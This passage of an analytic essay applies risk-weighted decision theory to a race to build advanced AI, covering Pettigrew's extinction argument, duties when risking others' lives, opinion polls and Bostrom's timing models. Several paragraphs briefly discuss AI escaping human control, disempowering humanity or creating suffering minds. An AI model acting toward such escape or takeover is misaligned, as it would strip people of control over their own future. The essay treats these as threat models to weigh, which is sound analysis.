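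Experts disagree widely about the danger. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites older estimates for this century that include 16.6% from Ord for existential catastrophe, a median of 19% from a 2008 conference, and 50% from Martin Rees for the collapse of civilization. The informal survey of people who work on AI risk produced an even wider range. Estimates of the American lead over China also differ, but only by months. This is some reason to think the danger is the less well-known quantity, though a lead of a few months is weak evidence of who would eventually win.

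Thorstad points out that ambiguity aversion can also count against efforts to prevent a catastrophe, because it is often unclear how much they would achieve. That applies to holding back. If a slower pace might do nothing to reduce the 18% risk, the lowest value for holding back falls to 0.623, below the 0.722 for racing. An ambiguity-averse government would therefore want evidence that the extra time would make systems safer, as well as evidence that racing is dangerous.

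If considering only the most pessimistic estimate seems too gloomy, a milder rule is to average it with the central estimate, giving the central estimate more weight the more the decision-maker trusts it. In the case where both risks might double, this rule favours holding back if the weight on the central estimate is below about 54%. Other rules allow any option that is best on at least one plausible set of probabilities. In the same case, racing is best on the central estimates and holding back is best on the pessimistic ones, so these rules would let a government choose either.

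## Risk aversion when tyranny is the worst outcome

Some advocates of racing fear a permanent tyranny so cruel that it would be better for nobody to exist. If they are right that a rival's victory could bring this about, risk aversion is a reason to race.

With *v* at −1, racing had an expected value of 0.328 and holding back −0.18. Catastrophe, at 0, is then the middle outcome. Risk-weighted expected utility now starts from −1 and adds two improvements, first escaping the rival's victory and then achieving the preferred side's. With a *k* of 2, this gives

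Racing: −1 + 0.754² + 0.574² = −0.10

Holding back: −1 + 0.46² + 0.36² = −0.66

Racing is still the better of the two, but certain extinction would score 0, which beats both.

| *k* | Racing | Holding back | Certain extinction beats racing if *v* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.328 | −0.180 | −2.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.090 | −0.472 | −1.26 |
| 2 | −0.102 | −0.659 | −0.76 |
| 3 | −0.382 | −0.856 | −0.33 |

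Someone who maximizes expected value would prefer certain extinction to racing only if the rival's victory were more than twice as bad as the preferred side's would be good. With a *k* of 3, they would prefer extinction even if the rival's victory were only a third as bad.

Racing beats holding back in every row, and would do so under any risk function that rises with probability, because it gives a better chance both of avoiding the worst outcome (75% against 46%) and of getting the best one (57% against 36%). This holds for every negative *v*. So no *k* favours holding back when the rival's victory is worse than extinction (*v* below 0), whereas a large enough *k* does whenever *v* is above 0.

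With the same values, a higher risk of catastrophe can also improve a government's score. Suppose a government with a *k* of 2 held back from racing for some other reason. Raising its risk of catastrophe from 10% to 18% would improve its score from −0.66 to −0.63, because some of the added catastrophes would replace victories for the rival. If it raced, extra risk would lower its score at first, but once the total risk passed about 48%, any further increase would raise the score.

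Maximin ranks certain extinction first and still ranks racing and holding back equally. Minimax regret favoured holding back when *v* was positive, but now racing and holding back tie, because the worst mistake under either is to let the rival win when the other choice would have brought victory. Maxipok never favours certain extinction, because it has no chance of an OK outcome.

### A small chance of tyranny

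Few people are sure that a rival's rule would be worse than extinction. More people think it would probably be tolerable but might be monstrous. Suppose the rival's victory is worth 0.6 in most cases but has a small chance of being worth −1.

When the rival's future was certain to be worth 0.6, holding back scored 0.456 and racing 0.406 at a *k* of 3. A 3.7% chance of the monstrous outcome cancels that lead, and a 0.3% chance cancels the tiny lead at a *k* of 2. At 6%, racing is the better choice whatever *k* is. Anyone who wants to hold back out of risk aversion therefore has to be very confident that the rival would not create a world worse than none, or think that such a world could come about just as easily in other ways.

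### Pettigrew's argument for extinction

The preference for certain extinction at *v* = −1 is a small version of Pettigrew's argument about the whole future of humanity. Pettigrew considers four possible futures. The unit of value is one year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness, so ten billion people living that well for a billion years are worth 10¹⁹.

| Future | Value | Probability at present |
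|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

In the miserable future, most people live in constant pain, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. A donor can give money to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which raises that chance by the same amount and tries to make extinction painless. Either gift changes the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion to their present values.

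The Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected value. It adds about a billion years of extraordinary happiness, whereas saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 ordinary years. But Pettigrew finds that the order reverses for a donor with a *k* above 1.5, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second, and the Happy Future Fund last.

This happens because the risk function shrinks small probabilities of the best outcomes and enlarges small probabilities of the worst ones. With a *k* of 1.5, the happy future's probability of 1 in 100,000 becomes a weight of about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable future's probability of 1 in 10 million becomes a weight of 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future therefore gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely.

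Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any probability of extinction and for a wide range of effects that the donation might have on that probability. Counting animals and digital minds doesn't strengthen the case for the Happy Future Fund, because a miserable future could contain more of them too. If art and science made the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable, a donor with a *k* of 1.5 would switch back to the Happy Future Fund, but for a donor with a *k* of 1.6 the factor would have to be about 8. Pettigrew rejects the view that the existence of intelligent beings is good in itself, even when they suffer, because such beings matter for what they can do and enjoy, and in the miserable future they never get to do or enjoy it.

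The test most like the AI race assumes that both charities also spend some of the money on making the future better, if there is one. When *k* is 1.5, the Happy Future Fund then quickly overtakes the Quiet End Foundation. When *k* is 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until the spending has made happiness almost ten times more likely relative to misery.

Changing the probability of a very good future matters more. Pettigrew assumes that it is extremely low, while in the running example the preferred side has at least a 36% chance of winning. If the happy future had a 10% chance and the miserable one 0.1%, keeping the ratio at a hundred to one, the order would reverse only if *k* were above about 3. Someone who would prefer 35 birds for certain to an even chance of 100 could then support the Happy Future Fund.

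Pettigrew challenges longtermism, the view that securing a long and good future is among the most urgent priorities, and in particular the step from "this future contains the most good" to "maximize the expected amount of good". Pettigrew does not advise anyone to hasten extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the ethical assumptions, but remains agnostic.

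### How bad the worst future could be

Pettigrew makes the worst future exactly as bad as the best one is good, but it could be much worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings living very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose this is about to happen, and somebody can build a machine that will either end civilization painlessly beforehand or make the hell ten times as large. It seems plausible that the machine is worth building only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. If so, ten times as many tortured beings are ten times as bad. Since we can always imagine a still larger hell, badness would have no limit.

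Goodness may have an upper limit, because a utopia ten times as large does not seem anything like ten times as good. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If badness has no upper limit and a single happy civilization of ordinary size is already near the limit for goodness, a universe devoted to misery would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future would be good. Humanity's survival would then have a negative expected value if the chance of such a universe were above 1 in 10²², even without risk aversion. A government with these values should judge racing almost entirely by whether it makes that universe less likely.

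MacAskill and Assadi use this as an objection to the view that value has an upper limit. It is also a reason to distrust the arithmetic, since nobody can distinguish a probability of 1 in 10²² from one a thousand times larger or smaller.

The worst possible life may also be more bad than the best possible life is good. Persson and Savulescu, in *On the prospects of longtermism*, point out that the pain of the worst tortures is more intense than the greatest pleasure, and that no form of joy matches chronic depression. But this asymmetry may be an accident of evolution. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes and can gain nothing comparable in that time, so fear and pain had to be stronger than delight. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that other kinds of mind could have joys as great as our worst pains.

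### How likely lasting misery is

MacAskill has argued elsewhere that the worst futures are much less likely than the best, because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Even atrocities are usually a means to something else. Persson and Savulescu agree about motives but deny that this makes hellish futures very unlikely. They argue that harm is easier to cause than benefit, so people can cause enormous harm by mistake or as a side effect. For example, anyone with a car could kill a crowd of people, but hardly anyone could save as many.

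This reply is more convincing about collapse than about lasting misery. Harm is easy to cause because living bodies and societies depend on many parts working together. But a regime that kept ten billion people in misery for a billion years would depend on this too, so it would be just as easy to break. Persson and Savulescu could answer that a bad world is still easier to maintain than a good one. That may be true over a few years of hunger or war, but it gives little reason to expect misery to last a billion years.

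History gives some support to the optimists. Even the most successful totalitarian regimes rarely survive more than a few decades, according to *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. AI could help a dictator last longer, but anyone seeking permanent rule would still face formidable barriers.

80,000 Hours' longer profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, divides the danger into three steps: totalitarian regimes have to arise, one of them has to dominate the world, and its rule has to last. Stephen Clare, who wrote the profile, puts the chance that such a regime will control the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000, according to *David Althaus's Shortform*. One of his reasons is that other countries have a strong incentive to resist. Althaus thinks it considerably more likely that a totalitarian regime will control a non-trivial part of humanity's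 future, though he has not thought about the number at length. The two estimates are compatible, because a regime can control part of the future without ruling the world.

Clare's figure is high enough for Pettigrew's argument even if only one permanent regime in about 330 made most lives not worth living. The chance of lasting misery would then be 1 in 10 million, and the argument fails only if that chance is below about 1 in 100 million. Below that level, preserving the mediocre future outweighs the tiny added risk of misery at any ordinary *k*.

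Clare's estimate of 1 in 30,000 is far too low to justify racing in the running example. Suppose every such regime came from a victory by the rival and was miserable. The rival has a 54% chance of winning if the preferred side holds back, so the probability of such a regime given a rival victory would be about 1 in 16,000. That is far below the 0.3% needed to overturn even a tiny lead for holding back. Anyone who argues for racing out of fear of a world worse than extinction has to think either that Clare's estimate is much too low or that winning the AI race would remove most of the barriers Clare has in mind.

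Some readers of Pettigrew's argument doubted that a miserable future could last, because people whose lives were unbearable could end them. They argued that a ruler with enough control to prevent this could as easily make people content. But people often go on living when their lives are not worth living, out of hope, an instinct for survival or a sense of duty. Rulers might also fail to notice the suffering or not care enough to remove it. The objection is weakest for digital minds, which might have no way of ending their lives unless their makers gave them one.

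### Which outcomes could lead to misery

*v* would be −1 only if the rival were far worse than most participants in the debate describe. The essay on a Chinese-led future predicted fairly high average welfare, and niplav gave such a future at least 80% of the value of one led by an international consortium. Repression alone doesn't make most lives worse than not existing. The rival would have to become much crueller after winning, or cause vast suffering among beings it didn't care about.

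The preferred side could also do the latter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes *s-risks*, or suffering risks, as futures with orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, and artificial minds that people create carelessly could be among the victims. Pettigrew notes that over the last few centuries the average welfare of livestock has fallen sharply, while human welfare has risen and the number of farm animals has grown dramatically. Democracies have taken part in this. A preferred side that wins as a democracy may also not stay one. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken voting and consumer choice even without a sudden takeover.

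The third possible source is AI that escapes human control. The running example gives catastrophe a value of 0, but an AI could keep people alive in bad conditions or create suffering minds. People disagree about whether it would be crueller than a human dictator. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AI systems would plausibly live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because current models are nicer, more patient and more honest than people. It concedes that heavier training on economically useful tasks could make later models less nice. In the discussion that followed, one reader recalled that people who had considered the question before had mostly concluded that a human takeover was probably better.

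All three sources fit into one condition. Let *s* be the chance that a victory by the rival leads to lasting misery, *t* the chance that a victory by the preferred side does, and *m* the chance that a catastrophe turns out to be misery and not extinction. Of the probability that racing takes from the rival's victory, about 73% goes to the preferred side's victory and 27% to catastrophe. Racing therefore makes misery less likely only if

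*s* is greater than about 0.73 × *t* + 0.27 × *m*

If misery is equally likely whether the rival wins, the preferred side wins or catastrophe occurs, racing doesn't change the overall chance of misery. If the chances are 5% for the rival, 2% for the preferred side and 2% for catastrophe, racing lowers the overall chance from about 3.6% to 2.7%. But if the chance for catastrophe is 15% instead of 2%, racing raises the overall chance slightly. An extremely risk-averse government that feared misery most would then hold back, even though it thought the rival more than twice as likely as its own side to bring misery.

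### Replies to the conclusion

Many people would take Pettigrew's result as evidence against risk-weighted expected utility. The theory's main attraction is that it fits ordinary judgments about risk, and most people would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of misery when a wonderful future is a hundred times more likely. A defender can answer that expected value also has strange implications about the distant future, such as that we should let a million people die today to make a billion-year future very slightly more likely. But the case for expected value does not rest only on fitting our intuitions, so a bad fit damages it less.

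Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, find another odd result. Suppose civilizations on Earth and on a nearby planet will both become utopias, with a probability of 70%, or both become dystopias. Each utopia is worth 100 and each dystopia −100. With a *k* of 2, the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so humanity would be better off extinct. If humanity waits before dying out, it has an even chance of developing the technology to prevent a civilization from arising on the other planet too. The theory nevertheless favors dying out now, at −2, over dying out later, at −15.5, although one would expect someone who thinks the gamble unacceptable to wait. This happens because the chance of preventing both civilizations adds a middling outcome, which lowers the weight of the best result by more than it lowers the weight of the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave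 open whether this is a good enough reason to give up the theory.

Their practical objections apply even if the theory is right. Hardly anyone would agree to voluntary extinction, so hastening it would probably mean war, engineered disease, climate change or reckless progress in AI, any of which could leave survivors in a worse world. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention that advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing it, an outcome whose chance is *m* in the condition above. A government that raced because it believed catastrophe was better than tyranny might therefore end up with a tyranny run by machines.

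They also argue that someone who fears a miserable future should work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism and factory farming. If the chance of misery falls by the same amount either way, it is better to replace it with a good or middling future than with extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. A supporter of extinction could reply that these threats are hard to remove and may return. 80,000 Hours is only modestly hopeful about preventing entrenched totalitarianism, and lists a few measures that might make it somewhat less likely.

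Modest progress on safeguards against permanent rule could still change the decision about racing. For example, a government with a *k* of 3 should race if it gives the rival's victory a 10% chance of being worth −1 and otherwise values it at 0.6. If safeguards cut that chance to 3%, the same government should hold back.

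## Taking the risk on behalf of other people

So far *k* has described the decision-maker's attitude to risk. In the running example, leaders with a *k* of 1.5 would race and leaders with a *k* of 3 would not. But racing exposes everyone on Earth to the extra risk of catastrophe, including people in the rival country and in countries that are not racing. Few of them would want their survival to depend on a president's or chief executive's tolerance for risk.

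*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a review of the philosophical debate, illustrates the problem with a choice between two treatments for a life-threatening condition. One shortens the patient's life by two years for certain. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all, so it is slightly better on average. A patient could reasonably choose either. It is less clear what a doctor or relative should choose on the patient's behalf. They might be free to follow their own attitude to risk, or have to follow the patient's, or have to use one particular attitude for everybody. The review finds none of the existing arguments conclusive.

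### Buchak's Risk Principle

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) defends the *Risk Principle*. Under this principle, someone deciding for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise assume that the person is as risk-averse as a reasonable person could be.

Buchak applies the rule to climate policy with invented figures. Unrestricted emissions carry a 5% chance of drastic warming, which would lower future people's well-being by 10,000 units, and otherwise raise it by 500. Limits on emissions cut the chance to 1% but give up the benefit. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected value even for future people, but those with a *k* of 2.5 would prefer the limits. Since nobody knows how cautious future people will be, Buchak concludes that we should choose the limits.

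Buchak tentatively suggests that a reasonable person could care five times as much about the worse half of possible outcomes as about the better half, but hardly more than that. This means a *k* of about 2.6. In the running example, holding back then scores 0.484 and racing 0.453, so leaders who would race on their own judgment should hold back. They could race only if the rival's future were no more than about half as good as the preferred side's. Just under a 3% chance of a tyranny worth −1 would again reverse the verdict.

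The argument for making caution the default is that we should choose for others in a way that nobody could fault. For example, a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but doesn't need permission to fix the belts first and arrive late, even if all the passengers would rather have gone without. Buchak admits to not knowing why someone who misses a wonderful outcome because of our caution can't complain as well, but defends the principle on the grounds that it fits how we ordinarily make decisions and judge complaints.

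One possible explanation comes from fairness. Buchak (2026) argues that making a risky choice for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across several. In an earlier form of this idea, a person's possible futures are like different people, and the worst-off among them deserves special concern. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* points out that it is unclear why this reasoning should stop applying once we learn that the person likes risk.

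The carpool driver also has an option that is safe for everyone, but there is no such option in the race. If the passengers were escaping a wildfire, the driver would need a good reason to stop and mend the seatbelts. People who fear the rival think holding back in the race needs similar justification.

### The roped climbers

Pettigrew supports a similar principle with a case about mountaineers. Eight climbers have roped themselves together on a snow-covered mountain. Their leader reaches a stretch where a fall would drag down the whole group and injure everyone severely, and where turning back later would be nearly impossible. The weather is changing, so the leader has no time to ask the others. All eight agree on how good it would be to reach the summit and how bad it would be to get injured, but the leader knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader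 should turn back, even though most of the group would accept the risk.

Pettigrew still finds Buchak's version too strict. If very strong evidence shows that someone likes risk, it would be odd to treat them as cautious because of a one-in-a-million chance that they are. Pettigrew would take the evidence into account but give cautious attitudes more weight than the evidence alone supports. Decisions for groups need a similar compromise. Some reasonable people think the dangers of nuclear power outweigh its benefits, yet a government may build nuclear power stations if the vast majority disagree.

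Pettigrew also limits the principle to choices that could harm someone. Suppose you are choosing a holiday for yourself and a cautious friend. Budapest will certainly be very good, while Bucharest might be merely good or wonderful. You may choose Bucharest, because the worst that can happen is a good holiday. Some evidence suggests that people make this distinction in practice. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) reports a meta-analysis in which people chose more cautiously for others than for themselves when losses were possible, but not when they could only gain. Another meta-analysis, which the review of the debate discusses, found no consistent shift towards caution.

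Racing could harm people, so Pettigrew's principle applies. To find a group's attitude to risk, Pettigrew suggests averaging its members' risk functions, with extra weight for the cautious members. Suppose humanity divides as the climbers do, with five people in eight maximizing expected value and three in eight having a *k* of 3. If everyone counts equally, racing is ahead by 0.005. If each cautious person counts about 1.3 times as much as each of the others, holding back is better. Pettigrew doesn't specify the extra weight, so the principle doesn't settle a close case like this one. Pettigrew thinks most people are risk-averse enough that the argument for hastening extinction applies to everyone, including those who are not risk-averse themselves.

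The climbers agree about what they want, but people in the rival country may not think the preferred side's victory would be better. Suppose some of them reverse the original values, giving their own side's victory a value of 1 and the preferred side's 0.6. For them, racing has an expected value of 0.590 and holding back 0.756. If more than about 18% of the people affected think this way and everyone else accepts the original values, holding back is better on average even without risk aversion, because opposite opinions about the winner partly cancel out while everyone loses from a catastrophe.

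*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) reports Pettigrew's answer to this. The right moral theory may settle how good each outcome is, so we only have to justify our choice of risk function to others. A government could then say that people in the rival country are mistaken about which victory would be better for them, but the rival's government could say the same about people in the preferred country.

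### Do other people's attitudes count at all?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we should usually take other people's risk attitudes into account. If a risk attitude is just someone's way of pursuing their goals, we can care about how their life goes without adopting it. If it reflects what is in their interest, a puzzle arises. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the kind of preferences Allais described, and a government must choose between two policies.

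| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, Ann | Small benefit | Small benefit | Small benefit |
| First policy, Bob | Large benefit | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second policy, Ann | Large benefit | Nothing | Small benefit |
| Second policy, Bob | Small benefit | Small benefit | Nothing |

Ann prefers the first policy because it guarantees her something. Bob prefers it because it gives him a chance of the large benefit, and he will probably get nothing under either policy. But in every column the two policies provide the same benefits and differ only in who gets which, so an impartial government should be indifferent between them. If following people's risk attitudes were in their interest, the first policy would be better for both people but no better overall. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the most promising response is to deny that risk attitudes show what is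 in a person's interest.

They make an exception for elected representatives and legal proxies, who may have to act as the people they represent would want. This gives a democratic government more reason than a private company to consider its citizens' attitudes. The exception doesn't cover the more than 95% of humanity who live outside the United States. Buchak would add that a small group can decide for a larger one only if the larger group has authorized it or if it is representative of the larger group. An American government has authority from its own voters, but it meets neither condition for the rest of the world. A company's board doesn't meet either condition even within the United States.

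Rejecting Buchak's principle does not by itself permit leaders to race. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that the lead climber should turn back because of a duty to avoid significant risks of harm to which people have not consented. This explains why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. They don't claim that the duty exists, only that it explains our intuitions better than Pettigrew's principle does. If it does exist, it counts strongly against racing, because almost nobody has consented to an 8-point increase in the risk of catastrophe.

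### People who may never exist

Another objection is that the choice affects who will be born. Derek Parfit observed that large policies change when people meet and have children, and so eventually change who makes up the whole population. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show why this matters with the example of a woman deciding when to have a child. A child born in her turbulent twenties would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born in her stable thirties, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice, because the cautious child would favour waiting and the bold child would favour the earlier gamble.

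The race could create the same problem, since different people would exist, with different upbringings, depending on which side won. Pettigrew would still reject a risky option if it would be wrong for each possible population. For this to rule out racing in the running example, every population that might exist would have to be cautious enough to prefer holding back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think such agreement is unlikely.

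Mogensen finds a deeper difficulty. Respecting people's attitudes to risk seems to require first working out how good a gamble is for each person, using that person's own risk function, and then combining the results. The first step is impossible for someone who might never exist, because a person has no level of well-being in an outcome where they don't exist. One could set that level at zero, but Mogensen doesn't find this credible and compares it to assigning a temperature to logic. One could also consider only people who are certain to exist. Mogensen thinks this is reasonable, but it makes respect for risk attitudes largely irrelevant to the long-run future.

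It is still relevant to the race. If advanced AI causes a catastrophe within the next ten years, well over four fifths of its victims will be people alive today. They exist whichever option the government chooses, so neither the puzzle about the two children nor Mogensen's difficulty applies to them. The objection that risk attitudes don't count at all does apply to them, except perhaps when their elected government makes the decision.

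Someone who values the race's outcome mainly for its effect on trillions of future lives therefore can't say they are being cautious, or bold, on those people's behalf. They would need some other reason for their choice of *k*. But the people already alive have their own claim, which still counts however many people live in the future.

### Causing a catastrophe and letting a rival win

Most people think it is worse to push a stranger into a river than to fail to pull one out. Similarly, the preferred side might cause a catastrophe if it races but would only risk allowing a rival to win if it holds back. In the running example, racing loses 0.048 through extra catastrophes and gains 0.086 through extra victories for the preferred side. Holding back is therefore better for anyone who gives a loss they cause more than about 1.8 times the weight of an equal gain they fail to bring about.

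This distinction matters even more if the rival is reckless. Suppose each side's systems account for half of the 10% risk when the preferred side holds back, and the preferred side's systems account for all of the 18% risk when it races. Racing would then add 8 points to the total risk but 13 points to the risk of a catastrophe that the preferred side causes. Supporters of racing could answer that the victims wouldn't care who built the system that killed them.

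A better reply is that governments have a duty to protect their citizens from foreign domination. A government that stands by can't plead that it only allowed the domination to happen, just as a lifeguard can't plead this after watching a swimmer drown. The philosopher Luc Bovens has argued that people who decide for others may be especially cautious because they can't let terrible things happen "on my watch". But *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* notes that someone could use the same words to defend taking a risk, if caution would deprive people of their only chance of a minimally decent life. A president could say them about either human extinction or conquest by the rival.

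A government's duty to protect its citizens makes the distinction between causing harm and allowing it less important, but doesn't settle whether the government should race. Citizens also need protection from a catastrophe that their own government hastens. And a duty to one's own citizens is a weak justification for endangering billions of foreigners, most of whom threaten nobody. A company can't appeal to this duty unless a government has given it the task of national defence. How much such duties should count against the value of the outcomes depends on which moral theory is right.

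### What the public thinks

If the attitudes of living people matter, surveys might show what they are. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that eight in ten American adults want their government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the same poll, 64% said the pace of development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Slightly under half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, which is President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown.

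Other polls had similar results. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said about the right pace, 2% said too slowly, and 16% were not sure. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow development but not stop it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity.

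We can't infer a *k* from any of these answers. Someone might say that AI is moving too fast because they are risk-averse, because they think catastrophe is likely, or because they don't much mind who wins. In the running example, a person who maximizes expected value and puts *v* at 0.8 would want to hold back, and so would a person with a *k* of 3 who puts *v* at 0.6. Many respondents may also have been thinking about jobs. And wanting AI in general to slow down is different from wanting one's own country to slow down while a rival carries on.

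The polls are better evidence about consent. Leaders who race can hardly claim that the American public has agreed to the danger when so few people want AI to move faster. They also can't point to general trust in their judgement. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Pew survey of 5,119 adults found that 67% don't trust the government to regulate AI and 59% distrust the companies.

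To measure attitudes to risk, a pollster would have to state the chances and outcomes of each gamble, as in the birdwatcher's choice between two reserves, and ask people which they prefer. The poll would also have to include people in China and the rest of the world, who would bear the same risk of catastrophe as Americans.

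## The verdict if only people alive today count

The largest numbers in the case for caution come from people who might live in the future. A *person-affecting view* counts benefits and harms to particular people, here those alive today, and gives no weight to creating anyone else, so it excludes Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives. Extinction would still be terrible, because it would kill about eight billion people. But all of those people will die anyway over the coming decades unless medicine becomes far better. If advanced AI could bring that improvement, going slowly would also lead to deaths.

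*Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book about advanced AI, already lists this as a reason for speed. Bostrom, who proposed maxipok, quantifies it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He finds that if only existing people matter, high risks of catastrophe are often worth taking.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, which people can safely decline to play. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, because a patient who declines it will soon die of the disease. Similarly, people are already dying without advanced AI, about 170,000 of them every day.

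Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone as safe from death as a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, whose risk of dying is about 0.07% a year. At a constant risk, average remaining life is one divided by the annual risk, or about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

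(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The 97% limit depends on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Under Buchak's theory, a *k* of 2.6, roughly the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable, lowers the 97% limit only to about 75%.

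### How long to wait for safer AI

Few people propose never building advanced AI, so Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Everyone faces a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year until the launch. If the launch comes after *t* years and carries a risk of *p*(*t*), the average remaining life is

40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *p*(*t*)) × 1,400

The first term is the life people enjoy before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Waiting makes sense as long as another year of research saves more expected life than that year's ordinary deaths destroy. An early launch is therefore better if safety research is very slow, because waiting adds little safety, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

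Suppose, in the running example, that either winner would extend lives equally well. Racing then gives people 1,148 more years of life on average. Holding back gives 1,260 if it causes no delay, but the first year of delay reduces that by about 30 years, and racing is better if the delay exceeds about 3.9 years. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of less than six months here, compared with more than ten million years in Bostrom's earlier argument from astronomical stakes.

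The model's constant death rate overstates the harm of delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people now alive die each year, but the actual figure is less than 0.8%, or about 62 million people a year at 170,000 a day. Most people now alive are young enough that their deaths are decades away. At the actual death rate, holding back in the running example would be worth a delay of more than ten years. The correction also affects when to launch. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, then under Bostrom's formula it is best to launch immediately at any risk below about 19%. With the actual death rate, that limit falls to about 6%.

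### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The table gives some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| What the model includes | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 20% risk, falling 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 2.6 years |
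| A 3% annual discount on later years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Life twice as good after success | No delay | 6.7 years | 1.9 years |
| Diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 2.3 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. It favours waiting unless life after success would be much better, because centuries of extra life lose most of their weight while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly all of it. Better lives after success favour going sooner, and if the improvement is large enough, discounting does too, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin.

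The last row adds the assumption that each extra year of life matters less than the one before. Bostrom relies on health economics studies suggesting that doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. A person with these preferences would stake their life on doubling it only if the chance of success was above 60%. The added assumption lengthens the delays only slightly. In the middle column, these cautious people still launch when the chance of killing everyone is about 21%.

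Giving priority to the worse off generally shortens the wait. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and the old and ill may not live to see a later launch. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though those populations are younger.

One way of ranking people by misfortune, however, would make the best delay much longer. Someone might think it bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live beyond that. The young would then have the strongest claim, since a failed launch could deprive them of a normal lifespan. Bostrom rejects this view because a successful AI could remove the things that make extra years unappealing in old age, such as pain and loneliness. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month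 of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Wealth and longer lives

The longevity argument doesn't depend on ignoring future people altogether. In a second model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each time, including people born later, and discounts the future. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but adopting it carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In it, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is close to 1, each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount of well-being.

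| γ | AI only speeds up growth | AI also doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Americans already value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year, so they would lose more by dying than they would gain by consuming more. This ceiling doesn't limit the gains from longer lives, which Jones describes as being in the same units as extinction risk. With a γ of 2, both the 10% and the 18% risks in the running example are too high if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if it also doubles their lifespans.

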